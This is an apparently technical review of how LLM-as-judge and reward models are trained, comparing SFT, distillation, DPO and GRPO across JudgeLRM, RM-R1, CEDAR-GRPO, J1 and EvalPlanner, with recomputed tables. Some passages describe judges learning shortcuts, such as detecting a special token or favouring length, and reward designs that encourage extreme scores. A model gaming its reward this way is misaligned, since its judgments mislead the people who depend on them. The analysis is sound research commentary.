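Suppose GPT-4 gave the two responses 8 and 6. A well-formatted judgment with the same scores earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 4.2. Scores of 8 and 7 earn 3.6 because they are close to GPT-4's, but the gap between them is too small for the confidence bonus. Scores of 9 and 3 earn 3.2, and 10 and 9 earn 3.0. A tie at 7 and 7 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the same as picking the wrong response.

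When the eight verdicts differ, the relation term dominates because it is worth 3.5 points. When all eight are right, this reward still gives a training signal, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would not. If seven judgments earn 3.0 and one earns 3.2 for its wider gap, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if only that one judgment had the right verdict. This happens because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.2 has as much effect as a correct verdict when nothing else varies. So on easy pairs the judge keeps learning to reproduce GPT-4's scores.

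In *Think-J*, a reward based on the difference between the two scores led the judge to give extreme scores. JudgeLRM's confidence term is less likely to encourage this because it is a fixed bonus, so widening the gap beyond GPT-4's adds no reward, and a judge that exaggerates its scores usually loses the larger absolute term.

### The results depend on the measure

Agreement is the share of examples on which the judge's verdict matches the label, with a tie as a third possible verdict. F1 is calculated for each verdict and then averaged. It combines precision (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) and recall (how often the judge gives the verdict when it is the correct one).

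| Judge | JudgeLM agreement | JudgeLM F1 | PandaLM agreement | PandaLM F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 72.29 | 71.23 | 68.50 | 51.57 |
| 3B, SFT | 83.58 | 75.05 | 70.57 | 66.10 |
| 3B, RL | 83.72 | 84.61 | 77.68 | 72.12 |
| 7B, untrained | 76.85 | 78.28 | 63.96 | 59.81 |
| 7B, SFT | 82.00 | 83.06 | 73.57 | 67.98 |
| 7B, RL | 83.74 | 84.73 | 78.28 | 75.05 |

RL beats SFT in all eight comparisons, which cover F1 and agreement on JudgeLM and PandaLM at 3B and 7B. RL's F1 gains over SFT are 9.56 points at 3B and 1.67 at 7B on JudgeLM, and 6.02 and 7.07 on PandaLM, with a mean of 6.08. The gains in agreement are smaller, averaging 3.4 points, and nearly all of that comes from PandaLM. On JudgeLM, SFT raised the 3B model's agreement by 11.29 points and RL raised it by 11.43, a difference of only 0.14.

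Chen and colleagues state that RL improved F1 by an average of 8.14 percent over SFT models of the same size. This figure doesn't match the table, where averaging the four relative gains gives 8.6 percent and dividing the total gain by the total SFT score gives 8.3 percent. It may be a relative gain left over from an earlier set of results, and should not be read as a gain of 8.14 points.

The largest F1 gain, 9.56 points at 3B, is also the least trustworthy, because agreement rose by only 0.14 points in the same comparison. The RL judge may recognise ties much better, or the two F1 scores may come from different formulas. On JudgeLM, the F1 of both untrained models, both RL judges and the 7B SFT judge equals $2PR/(P+R)$ to two decimals, where $P$ and $R$ are the precision and recall in the same row. For the 3B SFT judge, that formula gives 75.68, but the table has 75.05, which suggests that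 this score is an average of separate F1 values for each verdict. That difference is small, but the precision and recall in that row may also be averages of a different kind, which could affect the comparison more. Recall weighted by how often each label occurs equals agreement. Recall is within a point of agreement in the 7B SFT row and both RL rows, but 7.5 points below it in the 3B SFT row.

The PandaLM results don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence for RL. With about a thousand examples, each judge's agreement has a margin of error of two to three points, so RL's leads of 7.1 and 4.7 points are unlikely to be due to chance. A wider gap makes sense there because humans wrote PandaLM's labels, and an SFT judge that has learned to reproduce GPT-4's scores has an advantage when GPT-4 wrote the labels.

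### How much comes from the extra reward terms

An ablation on the 7B judge removed the two score-related reward terms, absolute and confidence, leaving only the format and relation terms, which are close to a plain verdict reward. PandaLM F1 fell from 75.05 to 70.36 and agreement from 78.28 to 75.78. The simpler reward still beat SFT by 2.4 points of F1 and 2.2 of agreement, so the removed terms account for about two thirds of RL's F1 gain over SFT on this test and half of its agreement gain. A lead of 2.2 points on a thousand examples could be due to chance, so the evidence that a verdict reward alone beats SFT here is weak.

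The score terms seem to help mainly with ties. Chen and colleagues also evaluated some of the judges on PandaLM without the tied examples, which make up about 10 percent of the test set, and counted any tie a judge predicted as a choice of the first response. The full 7B judge had an F1 of 83.47 on this version, and removing what they call the judge score reward, apparently the same two terms, lowered it to 82.44. Removing the terms thus lowered F1 by about one point without ties and by 4.7 points with them. A judge that writes separate scores has to give exactly the same number to two equally good responses, and the absolute term trains it to do that.

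Excluding ties also shrinks other gaps. RL's F1 gain over the untrained 7B model falls from 15.2 points to 9.0, and over the untrained 3B model from 20.6 to 8.7. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, trails the 7B judge by 2.6 points with ties and by 0.1 without. Neither SFT judge appears in this evaluation, so we can't tell how much of RL's lead over SFT would remain. It could be well under 7 points, since treating ties differently can change F1 a lot. Another ablation gave the judge a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens. Agreement stayed at 78.28, but F1 fell to 71.34.

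### Scores before reasons

Chen and colleagues print only one sample from the 7B SFT judge, for a PandaLM example where the task is to write study notes on the history of the USA. The first response is a paragraph that repeats the words "tumultuous" and "storied" and dates the country's founding to 1775. The second lists fourteen dated events, from independence in 1776 to the 21st Amendment in 1933. All three human annotators preferred the second.

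The SFT judge begins with "5,5", a tie. It then explains that both responses were relevant and accurate, and that "the response" lost marks for mentioning the same events twice. Repetition is a fault of the first response and a good reason to prefer the second, but the judge mentions it only after giving both scores. The RL judge discusses each response in turn, identifies the wrong founding date and the repetition, and then gives scores of 2 and 9.

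This order changes what the supervised loss trains. Let $s$ be the two scores and $e$ the explanation that follows. The loss on a complete judgment is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{score-first}} = -\log \pi_\theta(s \mid c) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(e \mid c, s)$$

In rationale SFT, the verdict term is $-\log \pi_\theta(l \mid c, r)$, but here the scores depend only on the question and the responses. The second term may still improve the scores indirectly, because learning to explain GPT-4's judgments changes the same parameters. At test time, however, stopping the judge after the two scores would not change any verdict.

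In the grid that separates rationale from objective, this SFT judge therefore belongs with answer-only SFT, and the RL judge differs from it in both respects. The experiment has no third arm to separate the effect of reasoning first from the effect of RL. The SFT sample also lacks the tags that the RL prompt requires, so the prompts probably differed as well. The RL prompt instructs the judge to evaluate each response in detail and avoid bias from order, length and style.

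It is unclear how much the order matters. In *Think-J*, untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored the same on RewardBench with and without a rationale, and answer-only SFT on that model beat rationale SFT. A judge that scores first is thus not always a weak baseline, and RL may have made the reasoning useful when prompting alone did not. But *Think-J* used different training data and a different benchmark, so its results can't replace the missing arm.

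A cheap control would be to take the same GPT-4 judgments and move the scores to the end. A supervised judge trained on that text would at least write its explanation first, although GPT-4 itself wrote those explanations to fit scores it had already given. Rejection-sampled SFT would match the RL arm more closely still. (*RM-R1* trains both an answer-only judge and one that imitates rationales.)

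### Does RL help most where judging needs reasoning?

Chen and colleagues argue that SFT helps least on tasks where judging takes reasoning, and that RL makes up for this. To test the claim, they grouped PandaLM examples into five categories by the application each task resembles, such as Netflix, Gmail or Google Search. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how much reasoning each judgment needed, and they counted judgments rated 5 or higher as needing reasoning. The table shows F1 for the 7B models.

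| Category | Examples | Need reasoning (%) | Untrained | SFT | RL | SFT gain over untrained | RL gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7 | 56.95 | 62.52 | 67.01 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| Life utility | 190 | 24.2 | 57.15 | 60.75 | 65.01 | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5 | 44.06 | 58.11 | 60.41 | +14.1 | +2.3 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5 | 50.08 | 58.43 | 60.15 | +8.4 | +1.7 |
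| Office productivity | 105 | 6.7 | 59.71 | 74.88 | 74.86 | +15.2 | 0.0 |

The gains of RL over SFT rise with the share of examples that need reasoning. A straight line fitted to the five points has a slope of 0.20 and explains 95 percent of the variance. The claim about SFT has weaker support. In a similar fit, SFT's gain over the untrained model falls by 0.41 points for each extra percentage point of reasoning examples, but the line explains only 53 percent of the variance, and a standard test on the five points gives a p-value of about 0.17.

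The gains of RL over SFT fit the line more closely than the data can justify. If exactly one of two judges is right on a fifth of the 105 office examples, the 95 percent margin on the difference in their accuracy is about nine points either way, and F1 is usually noisier when one verdict is rare. Yet all five gains lie within about a point of the line. Repeating the experiment with new examples would almost certainly scatter them more widely.

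The two trends are not independent evidence either, because both use the SFT score. If the SFT judge happened to do well on the office examples, SFT's gain over the untrained model would rise and RL's gain over SFT would fall. Comparing RL directly with the untrained model avoids this. RL's gains are then 10.1, 7.9, 16.4, 10.1 and 15.2 points, in the order of the table. They tend to shrink as the share of reasoning examples rises, with a slope of −0.21, though less steeply than SFT's. Chen and colleagues describe their positive trend in one place as a comparison with the untrained model, but their table shows that it holds only against SFT.

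Category averages can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because entertainment and office tasks differ in many other ways. The percentages in the table correspond to 141 examples that need reasoning and 561 that don't, and the two judges could have been compared directly on each group. If the trend line reflected the effect of reasoning alone, extending it to 100 percent would predict an RL gain of roughly 19 points on the first group, against a loss of about one point on the second. An effect that large would be easy to see even in 141 examples.

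The labels for reasoning are doubtful too. Chen and colleagues labelled 100 examples by hand and found close agreement with GPT-4's ratings, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But GPT-4 made a mistake on one of the two examples they print. The task is to solve $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two responses are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. GPT-4 rated the reasoning needed at 3 out of 10 and wrote that $x = 2$ is correct. Substituting 2 gives −20 and substituting 0 gives −24, so both responses are wrong, and the annotators called it a tie. The solution is $x = 4$. The example counts as one that needs no reasoning, even though a judge that did the arithmetic would get it right and GPT-4 apparently got it wrong because it didn't.

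Results for single applications give the claim a little more support. On 35 examples modelled on Wolfram Alpha, a service for mathematical and factual questions, the SFT judge was right 48.6 percent of the time and the RL judge 60.0 percent, a difference of four examples. RL also gained 4.5 points, or two examples, on tasks modelled on Gmail, which belongs to the office category, where reasoning is supposed to matter least.

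### Position bias without the supervised judge

Chen and colleagues also swapped the two responses on the JudgeLM test set and recorded how often each judge kept its verdict. The other columns show how often a judge favoured the first or second position.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders (%) | Favours first (%) | Favours second (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, scores first | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
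| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 77.11 | 12.96 | 9.93 | 3.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 84.50 | 5.39 | 10.11 | 4.72 |

RL raised consistency by 7.4 points over the untrained model, nearly all of it by weakening the preference for the first response. The preference for the second response did not change, so the RL judge now leans towards the second slightly more than the untrained model leaned towards the first.

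This table omits the Qwen SFT judge, so its only supervised judge is the published JudgeLM model, which has a different base model from the RL judge and scores before explaining. The base model alone makes a large difference. On PandaLM, the 7B JudgeLM model has an F1 of 61.92 and the Qwen model fine-tuned on the same training set has 67.98, a gain equal to nearly half of the gap between JudgeLM and the RL judge. The RL judge's 11-point lead over JudgeLM in consistency could likewise come from the newer base model, from reasoning first or from RL.

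Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that always picked the longer response would give the same verdict in both orders, however often it was wrong. Testing whether RL makes a judge more robust would require running the Qwen SFT judge on the same swapped pairs and comparing its position-consistent accuracy with the RL judge's.

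## RM-R1: distilled rationales, direct answers and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues released *RM-R1* in May 2025, and it appeared at ICLR 2026. Unlike the JudgeLRM experiments, it includes a supervised judge that reasons before giving a verdict. The group trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct by answer-only SFT, by distillation, and by distillation followed by GRPO. They did not run rationale SFT on the full set of preference pairs, so their results are more informative about the value of rationales than about the value of RL.

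### The pipeline

The training set has about 72,000 preference pairs, two thirds of them on reasoning tasks. Around 54,000 come from the Skywork collection, 10,000 from a mathematics data set and 8,000 from a coding data set built by inserting bugs into working code. Chen and colleagues first removed about 30 percent of the Skywork data because the rejected responses in that part consistently contained a special token that the accepted ones lacked. A judge trained on those pairs could have learned to detect the token instead of evaluating the responses.

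Training then went as follows:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 8,700 of the pairs. It got roughly a quarter of them wrong, mostly harder chat tasks.
2. For each mistake, o3 received Claude's rationale and the correct verdict, and wrote a corrected rationale.
3. The judge trained on all 8,700 rationales for one epoch.
4. GRPO trained the judge on about 64,000 pairs, with seven judgments per pair and a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

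About 6,500 of the rationales support a verdict that Claude reached unaided, and about 2,200 support a label that differs from Claude's verdict. Some of those 2,200 labels are probably wrong.

The judge classifies each task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning tasks include mathematics, coding and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. For these, the judge checks the two responses against its own solution. Chat tasks include open-ended conversation, rewriting and safety questions. For these, the judge has to justify its rubric and quote or summarise each response. Chen and colleagues give these instructions to the judges that start from Qwen's instruction models. The judges that start from DeepSeek's reasoning models get a shorter prompt that requires only an evaluation and a verdict.

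### The 32B comparison

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 32B judges on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB.

| Training | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT | about 9,000 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation | about 9,000 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Answer-only SFT | full set | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then answer-only SFT | full set | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
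| Distillation, then RL (RM-R1) | full set | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

The averages are as published, but the scores in the first row average 76.8 and those in the second average 79.1. The differences below are therefore calculated from the individual scores.

The first two rows are the closest to a matched comparison. Both judges trained on the same pairs with a supervised loss, but only one had rationales in its training text. That judge scored 2.3 points higher on average. Claude and o3 wrote the rationales, so this gain combines the benefit of reasoning before the verdict with whatever the judge learned from two stronger models.

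On the full set, RM-R1 leads answer-only SFT by 3.8 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning-based training beats answer-only training on equal amounts of data, and the table supports this conclusion. The two judges also differ in whether they write a rationale and whether they learned from a teacher, so the 3.8 points can't be attributed to RL alone.

Chen and colleagues describe the fourth row, distillation followed by answer-only SFT, as the direct comparison with RM-R1. Both judges start from a distilled model and then train on the full set, but the second stage differs in both training method and output. RL keeps rewarding judgments that contain a rationale, whereas answer-only SFT trains the judge to give only a verdict. Answer-only SFT raised the distilled judge's score by 2.2 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 6.6 on RMB, where the judge did no better than one never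 trained on rationales. The judge may retain the distilled knowledge but can't make much use of it after learning to answer immediately.

Chen and colleagues list learning rates and batch sizes for distillation and RL but not for answer-only SFT. They ran these comparisons only at 32B. The full recipe improved larger models more than smaller ones, so the gap between the training methods could be smaller at 7B or 14B.

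### Most of the deficit is on RMB

Answer-only SFT on the full set trails RM-R1 by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. The RewardBench gap could easily be due to chance. RMB has more than 25,000 examples, so the choice of examples can't explain the gap there, although a second training run might still give a different result.

Part of the RMB gap comes from how the benchmark is scored. Half of the overall score depends on finding the best response in a list, which requires a pairwise judge to get several comparisons right. RM-R1 scores 79.1 and 80.9 percent on the two pairwise parts of RMB but 63.6 and 68.2 percent on the two list parts. If the answer-only judge loses accuracy on lists in the same way, it trails RM-R1 by about five or six points in pairwise accuracy.

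Expanding the training data for answer-only SFT from 9,000 pairs to the full set raised its RewardBench score by 2.1 points but lowered its RMB score by 1.0. Scalar reward models trained on Skywork data show a similar pattern. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores 93.8 on RewardBench, higher than RM-R1, but only 60.2 on RMB. Training on only the labels in this collection seems to teach preferences that fit RewardBench well but transfer poorly to RMB.

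The comparison leaves out the untrained model's RMB score, which would show whether answer-only SFT damaged the judge or just failed to improve it. Damage is plausible because Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older and larger model with no judge training, scores 72.3 on RMB, more than six points above the answer-only 32B judge and almost level with RM-R1. If the untrained 32B model scores about as high, then answer-only SFT made it a worse judge, while distillation and RL mostly preserved the ability it already had.

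### What the RL stage adds

RM-R1 scores 2.1 points higher on average than the judge trained with distillation alone (2.0 using the published averages). The gain is 2.4 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on RM-Bench and 1.0 on RMB, so most of the large advantage on RMB existed before RL began.

The RL stage also added more than seven times as many preference pairs as distillation had used. Chen and colleagues trained answer-only SFT on both amounts, which gives a rough idea of the extra pairs' effect.

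| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only SFT, from 9,000 pairs to the full set | +2.1 | +0.6 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| From distillation on 9,000 pairs to RM-R1 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Difference | +0.3 | +2.2 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

If rationale SFT benefited as much from extra pairs as answer-only SFT did, RL would account for about 1.5 points, and almost the whole gain on RewardBench would come from the data. But there is no particular reason to expect equal benefits, because answer-only SFT lost accuracy on RMB as the data grew, and a judge trained on rationales might not.

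The comparison lacks an arm with rationale SFT on the full set. Having Claude and o3 write another 64,000 rationales would have cost a lot, but Chen and colleagues could have sampled judgments more cheaply from the distilled judge and fine-tuned it on those with the right verdict. The RL run generated about 450,000 judgments, seven for each of 64,000 pairs, and the distilled judge could have written a similar number. This rejection-sampled SFT would have had the same starting point and used the same pairs as RL.

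The reward curve suggests that the 14B judge learned something in the RL stage. Chen and colleagues plot about 60 batches of 1,024 pairs, roughly one pass over the RL data, and the mean reward rises from around 0.45 to around 0.7. With rewards of +1 and −1 the mean is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of correct verdicts, so accuracy rose from about 72 to about 85 percent. In a single pass the judge has never seen the pairs it is judging, so this is a fair measure of accuracy on new pairs from the training distribution. The gain there was some 12 points, compared with about 2 points for the 32B judge on the benchmarks, which suggests that much of what the judge learned was specific to these data sets. It would presumably have learned some of that from supervised training on the same pairs too. Its judgments stayed between about 760 and 840 tokens long, so the improvement did not come from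 writing more.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the length limit on judgments. They trained judges from DeepSeek's 14B reasoning model with limits of between 512 and 8,192 tokens per judgment, using GRPO and the same data for every judge, and tested each judge under its own limit. The average over the three benchmarks rose from roughly 76 percent at the lowest limit to roughly 80 at the highest, a gain about as large as RM-R1's lead over answer-only SFT at 32B. Some of the gain may be due to truncation, as reasoning models tend to write at length and a short limit can cut them off before the verdict. Still, the result is consistent with room to reason accounting for a good part of the difference between the 32B arms.

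The choice of supervised training before RL also affected the results. Two of the 32B judges were trained with GRPO on preference pairs from the same collection. One started from the Qwen instruction model with 8,700 distilled judgments, and the other from DeepSeek's reasoning model with none. Their averages are almost the same, at 81.2 and 81.5, but the DeepSeek-based judge scores 4.8 points higher on RM-Bench and 3.2 points lower on RMB. On RM-Bench's mathematics questions it scores 91.8 percent, against 80.2 for the Qwen-based judge. At 7B the DeepSeek-based judge has a much lower average (69.2 against 73.9) and scores 11 points lower on RMB. RL on this data did not remove the differences between starting points, so a small set of well-chosen rationales can matter as much as the RL stage that follows.

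### RL without distillation

A second ablation starts from the same 32B model and adds the parts of the recipe one at a time. Chen and colleagues report its results only on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Cold-start RL, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Cold-start RL, rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
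| Cold-start RL, rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then RL (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Cold-start RL with a plain prompt raised the average by 3.7 points, two thirds of the full recipe's 5.6-point gain. Asking for rubrics in the prompt added 0.6 points, sorting the tasks added 0.7, and distillation added 0.6. RL alone raised hard chat by 7.2 points and reasoning by 8.1, the largest gains in the table, though Chen and colleagues describe these gains as slight and call RL alone insufficient.

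Distillation did not improve performance in every category, although they write that it did. In the last two rows, it raised the chat score by 3.0 points, changed hard chat and safety by half a point or less, and lowered the reasoning score by 1.1. Without the chat category, the average would have dropped slightly. That category has only 358 pairs, so the benefit of distillation in this ablation comes from about eleven examples. Distillation appears to undo a side effect of cold-start RL, which had lowered the chat score from 95.8 to 92.5.

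Answer-only SFT scores 90.9 on RewardBench. That is 1.4 points above cold-start RL with a plain prompt, level with cold-start RL with rubrics and task sorting, and only half a point below the full recipe, which combines rationales, rubrics and RL. The case for the full recipe therefore depends on RM-Bench and RMB, but Chen and colleagues give no cold-start results on either. Cold-start RL might do as well as RM-R1 on RMB, which would make the distilled rationales unnecessary, or it might do as badly as answer-only SFT.

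The cold-start arms also differ from RM-R1 in their reward, which gives one point for correct formatting and one for the right verdict. This probably matters little, because Chen and colleagues found no significant difference when they tried a format reward in the main recipe.

Instability is a more serious concern. In the 14B runs, the cold-start judge's reward dropped sharply near the end of training, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting, while the distilled judge's reward kept rising. If the 32B cold-start runs had the same problem, their final checkpoints would understate what cold-start RL can do. An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate might have closed part of the gap. (Experiments with two other judges, UnifiedReward-Think and TIR-Judge, also test whether a supervised start helps.)

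The sickle-cell example suggests how distillation changes the rationales. The distilled and RL-trained judge gave accuracy the most weight. A cold-start judge with the same prompt put 40 percent on relevance, 30 percent each on comprehensiveness and clarity, and none on accuracy. It praised response A for its wide range of symptoms, said the explanation in response B might be unnecessary, and picked A. Chen and colleagues argue that weaker models rarely come up with good rubrics while exploring on their own, so RL has few good ones to reward. A single chosen example isn't enough to establish that, but the explanation makes sense because RL can reinforce only what the judge already writes.

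### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Chen and colleagues added the RL stage because they expected distillation alone to overfit. The slides for their ICLR talk say that "RL is known for better generalization". For the claim about overfitting, the paper cites *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues compare SFT and RL for foundation models in general. RM-R1 assumes the claim and doesn't test it for judges, since its experiments don't compare rationale SFT with RL on the same pairs.

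The ablation results only partly fit the premise. Answer-only SFT behaves as predicted, improving on RewardBench and getting slightly worse on RMB as the data grows. Distillation does not, since after one pass over 8,700 rationales the distilled judge was already within a point of RM-R1 on RMB, the benchmark where the answer-only judges did worst. The label-guided arm in *Generative Reward Models* is a clearer case of overfitting to rationales, though its high learning rate may have contributed.

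RL doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. The RL-trained JudgeLRM model that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 64.3 percent on the three benchmarks, while the 7B RM-R1 judge averaged 73.9 percent. JudgeLRM scored 75.2 on RewardBench, below the 77.5 that *Think-J* reports for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, although the prompts differ. However, JudgeLRM had outperformed its supervised counterpart on PandaLM's test set.

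In an appendix, Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for RL. Suppose a judge can rely on a sound criterion, such as accuracy, or on a shortcut, such as length. Let $D$ be the cases where the two disagree, $H$ the cases with high reward and $L$ those with low reward. They assume that SFT trains only on $H$, and that disagreement is more common in $L$. Then

$$\Pr[D] = \Pr[D \mid H]\Pr[H] + \Pr[D \mid L]\Pr[L] > \Pr[D \mid H]$$

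So the shortcut fails less often in the SFT data than it does in general. For example, if three quarters of cases have high reward, and the shortcut disagrees with the sound criterion in 5 percent of those and 45 percent of the rest, then the two disagree in 15 percent of all cases. Training a judge only on the high-reward cases, where they disagree 5 percent of the time, does less to discourage the shortcut than training it on all cases.

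The inequality follows directly from the assumption that disagreement is more common in low-reward cases, so the argument depends on that assumption. Rejection-sampled SFT drops the pairs that the judge never gets right, and those may well be the pairs where a shortcut fails. RM-R1's distillation kept such pairs, since o3 rewrote the rationales that Claude got wrong. Answer-only SFT also uses every labelled pair, so this kind of filtering can't explain its poor results on RMB. Where the argument applies, it favours any method that learns from low-reward cases, including DPO on stored judgments as well as online RL.

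### A matched test on another task

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of comparison that RM-R1 lacks, but on abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence). They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model on a pool of 2,400 examples. In one arm, the models learned to imitate synthetic rationales for those examples. In another, they were trained using GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. Both arms used the same starting models, the same output format and the same kind of small add-on weights. The table shows the average change from the starting model, in percentage points, over eleven tasks outside the training pool.

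| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale SFT | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| GRPO, correctness reward | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| GRPO, correctness and reasoning rewards | +8.15 | +7.31 |
| GRPO, correctness reward, general reasoning data | −0.80 | −1.73 |

With the same training pool, GRPO beat rationale SFT by 6.3 points on Qwen and 4.2 on DeepSeek. It scored higher on all eleven tasks with Qwen and on nine with DeepSeek. This is good evidence that training on rationales can fail to transfer when RL on the same examples succeeds, at least for models of this size and with this little data.

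A set of murder mysteries, in which the model has to name the culprit, strongly affects the average. On DeepSeek, SFT scored 29.6 percent on these and GRPO scored 56.4 percent. Excluding them reduces GRPO's lead in the average from 4.2 points to 1.9 on DeepSeek and from 6.3 to 5.1 on Qwen. The untrained models scored only 26.4 and 20.4 percent on the mysteries, which normally have two suspects, so guessing should get about half right. Scores that low suggest that many outputs contained no usable answer, and GRPO may partly have taught the models to finish with one.

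The task most similar to judging asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. GRPO scored higher than SFT on this task, by 5.0 points with Qwen and 1.5 with DeepSeek. The scores are multiples of 0.25 points, which implies about 400 examples, so the DeepSeek difference could easily be due to chance. Judging has the added difficulty that preference labels record opinions and are often noisy, whereas a puzzle usually has one correct answer.

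The third row of the table adds two rewards for the reasoning itself, and another language model scores that reasoning. One reward is for covering the evidence, and the other is for arguing from the evidence to the explanation instead of the reverse. With the correctness reward alone, the DeepSeek model's score for arguing in the right direction fell from 0.21 to 0.16 while its accuracy rose.

The last row is the strongest evidence that RL does not always generalise. Salimi and colleagues applied GRPO with the same kind of reward to a similar number of deductive and general reasoning problems. Afterwards, both models did slightly worse on the eleven tasks than they had before training or after SFT on the abductive examples.

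## J1 and EvalPlanner: the same 22,000 pairs with online and offline training

The RM-R1 experiments could not separate the effect of RL from that of the extra preference pairs that came with it. Two papers from Meta avoid this problem because their judges start from the same Llama models and train on the same 22,000 preference pairs. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, January 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, which uses rejection-sampled SFT followed by two rounds of DPO. In May, Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with GRPO. Four of EvalPlanner's five authors, including Saha, also worked on J1, so they knew the EvalPlanner baseline well. The comparison is mainly between offline and online training, and only an ablation in the EvalPlanner paper shows what SFT does by itself.

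### Preference pairs without annotators

The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and from the MATH data set. Saha and colleagues count 17,588 WildChat prompts and 4,141 MATH prompts, while the J1 paper gives round figures of 17,000 and 5,000. The J1 paper describes the two training sets as the same data in one place and the same data distribution in another, so the pairs may not all be identical.

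For the mathematics prompts, a Mixtral model wrote several solutions to each problem. A solution with the correct final answer became the better response, and one with a wrong answer became the worse. WildChat prompts have no answer key, so the worse response came from a method used in an earlier project, Self-Taught Evaluators. A language model changed the prompt into a related but different one and wrote a good answer to the new version. That answer served as the worse response to the original prompt.

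In one example, the user asks whether three objects can be arranged in a row with the bag left of the table, the table left of the box, and the box left of the bag. They can't, because the first two conditions put the bag left of the box. The altered prompt describes a possible order (bag, box, table), so a correct answer to it is wrong for the original.

This method needs no human labels, but the worse response in every WildChat pair answers a slightly different question. A judge could learn to spot that without learning much about which of two relevant answers people prefer. This limitation affects J1 and EvalPlanner equally.

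### The two recipes

An EvalPlanner judgment has three parts: a plan for evaluating answers to the prompt, an execution of the plan on the two responses, and a verdict. Training works as follows:

1. The untrained model writes five plans for each prompt without seeing the responses. It then executes each plan eight times, four times in each order of the responses, which gives 40 judgments per preference pair.
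2. The SFT stage uses 5,000 preference pairs and trains on one randomly chosen correct judgment for each.
3. The first DPO round uses the same 5,000 pairs and contrasts correct and incorrect executions of the same plan.
4. The updated judge writes 40 new judgments for each of the remaining 17,000 or so pairs, and the second DPO round trains on those.

The judges generate about 870,000 judgments in total, so this offline method has far more samples to choose from than the one in *Think-J*, where the judge generates one per pair. As with GRPO, a preference pair provides no training signal if the verdicts on it are all right or all wrong.

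However, this DPO setup has a weakness that GRPO doesn't share. Let $z$ be the plan, and let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be a correct and an incorrect execution of it, including their verdicts. The DPO loss depends on

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, e^+ \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, e^+ \mid c)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(z, e^- \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z, e^- \mid c)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^+ \mid c, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^+ \mid c, z)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^- \mid c, z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^- \mid c, z)}$$

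Both judgments in a pair begin with the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels in the DPO loss. Saha and colleagues write that DPO also teaches the judge to plan better, but with pairs built by their formula, it can improve plans only indirectly, through parameters shared by plans and executions. GRPO applies the advantage to every token, so it can directly reinforce criteria that tend to lead to correct verdicts.

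J1 has no SFT stage. It prompts the model to write reasoning that includes evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. Every preference pair appears in both orders within the same batch. Each judgment receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

### What SFT and DPO each add to EvalPlanner

Saha and colleagues tested the stages separately on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with 2,500 MATH prompts.

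| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 84.0 |
| Answer-only SFT | 86.2 |
| Rejection-sampled SFT | 86.8 |
| Rejection-sampled SFT, then DPO | 90.5 |

Adding a rationale to the SFT target raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and DPO added another 3.7. This agrees with the two earlier studies, in which learning from wrong judgments helped more than imitating right ones. But DPO was an additional stage and used many judgments per prompt, whereas SFT used only one. The number of judgments matters, since with three plans and four executions of each, the final score was 88.8 and DPO's gain over SFT was 2.0 points instead of 3.7.

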